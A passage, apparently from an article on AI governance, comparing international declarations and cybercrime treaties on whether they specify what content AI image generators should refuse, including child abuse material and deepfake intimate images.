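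Political declarations are similarly general. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration focused on risks from the most advanced systems, and that the United States and Britain didn't sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration. The Manchester Compact, which Britain proposed in November 2026 for its G20 presidency, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced themes don't include a list of harmful content, though negotiators could still add one.

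Criminal treaties are more specific. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 covers realistic images representing a child in sexually explicit conduct, although countries may opt out of that part. China and the EU, but not the United States, signed the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in October 2025. It covers child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Its definition of an intimate image requires a recording that was private when it was made, so it fits a stolen photo much better than a deepfake. Both treaties list acts for governments to punish but don't specify what a generator should refuse.
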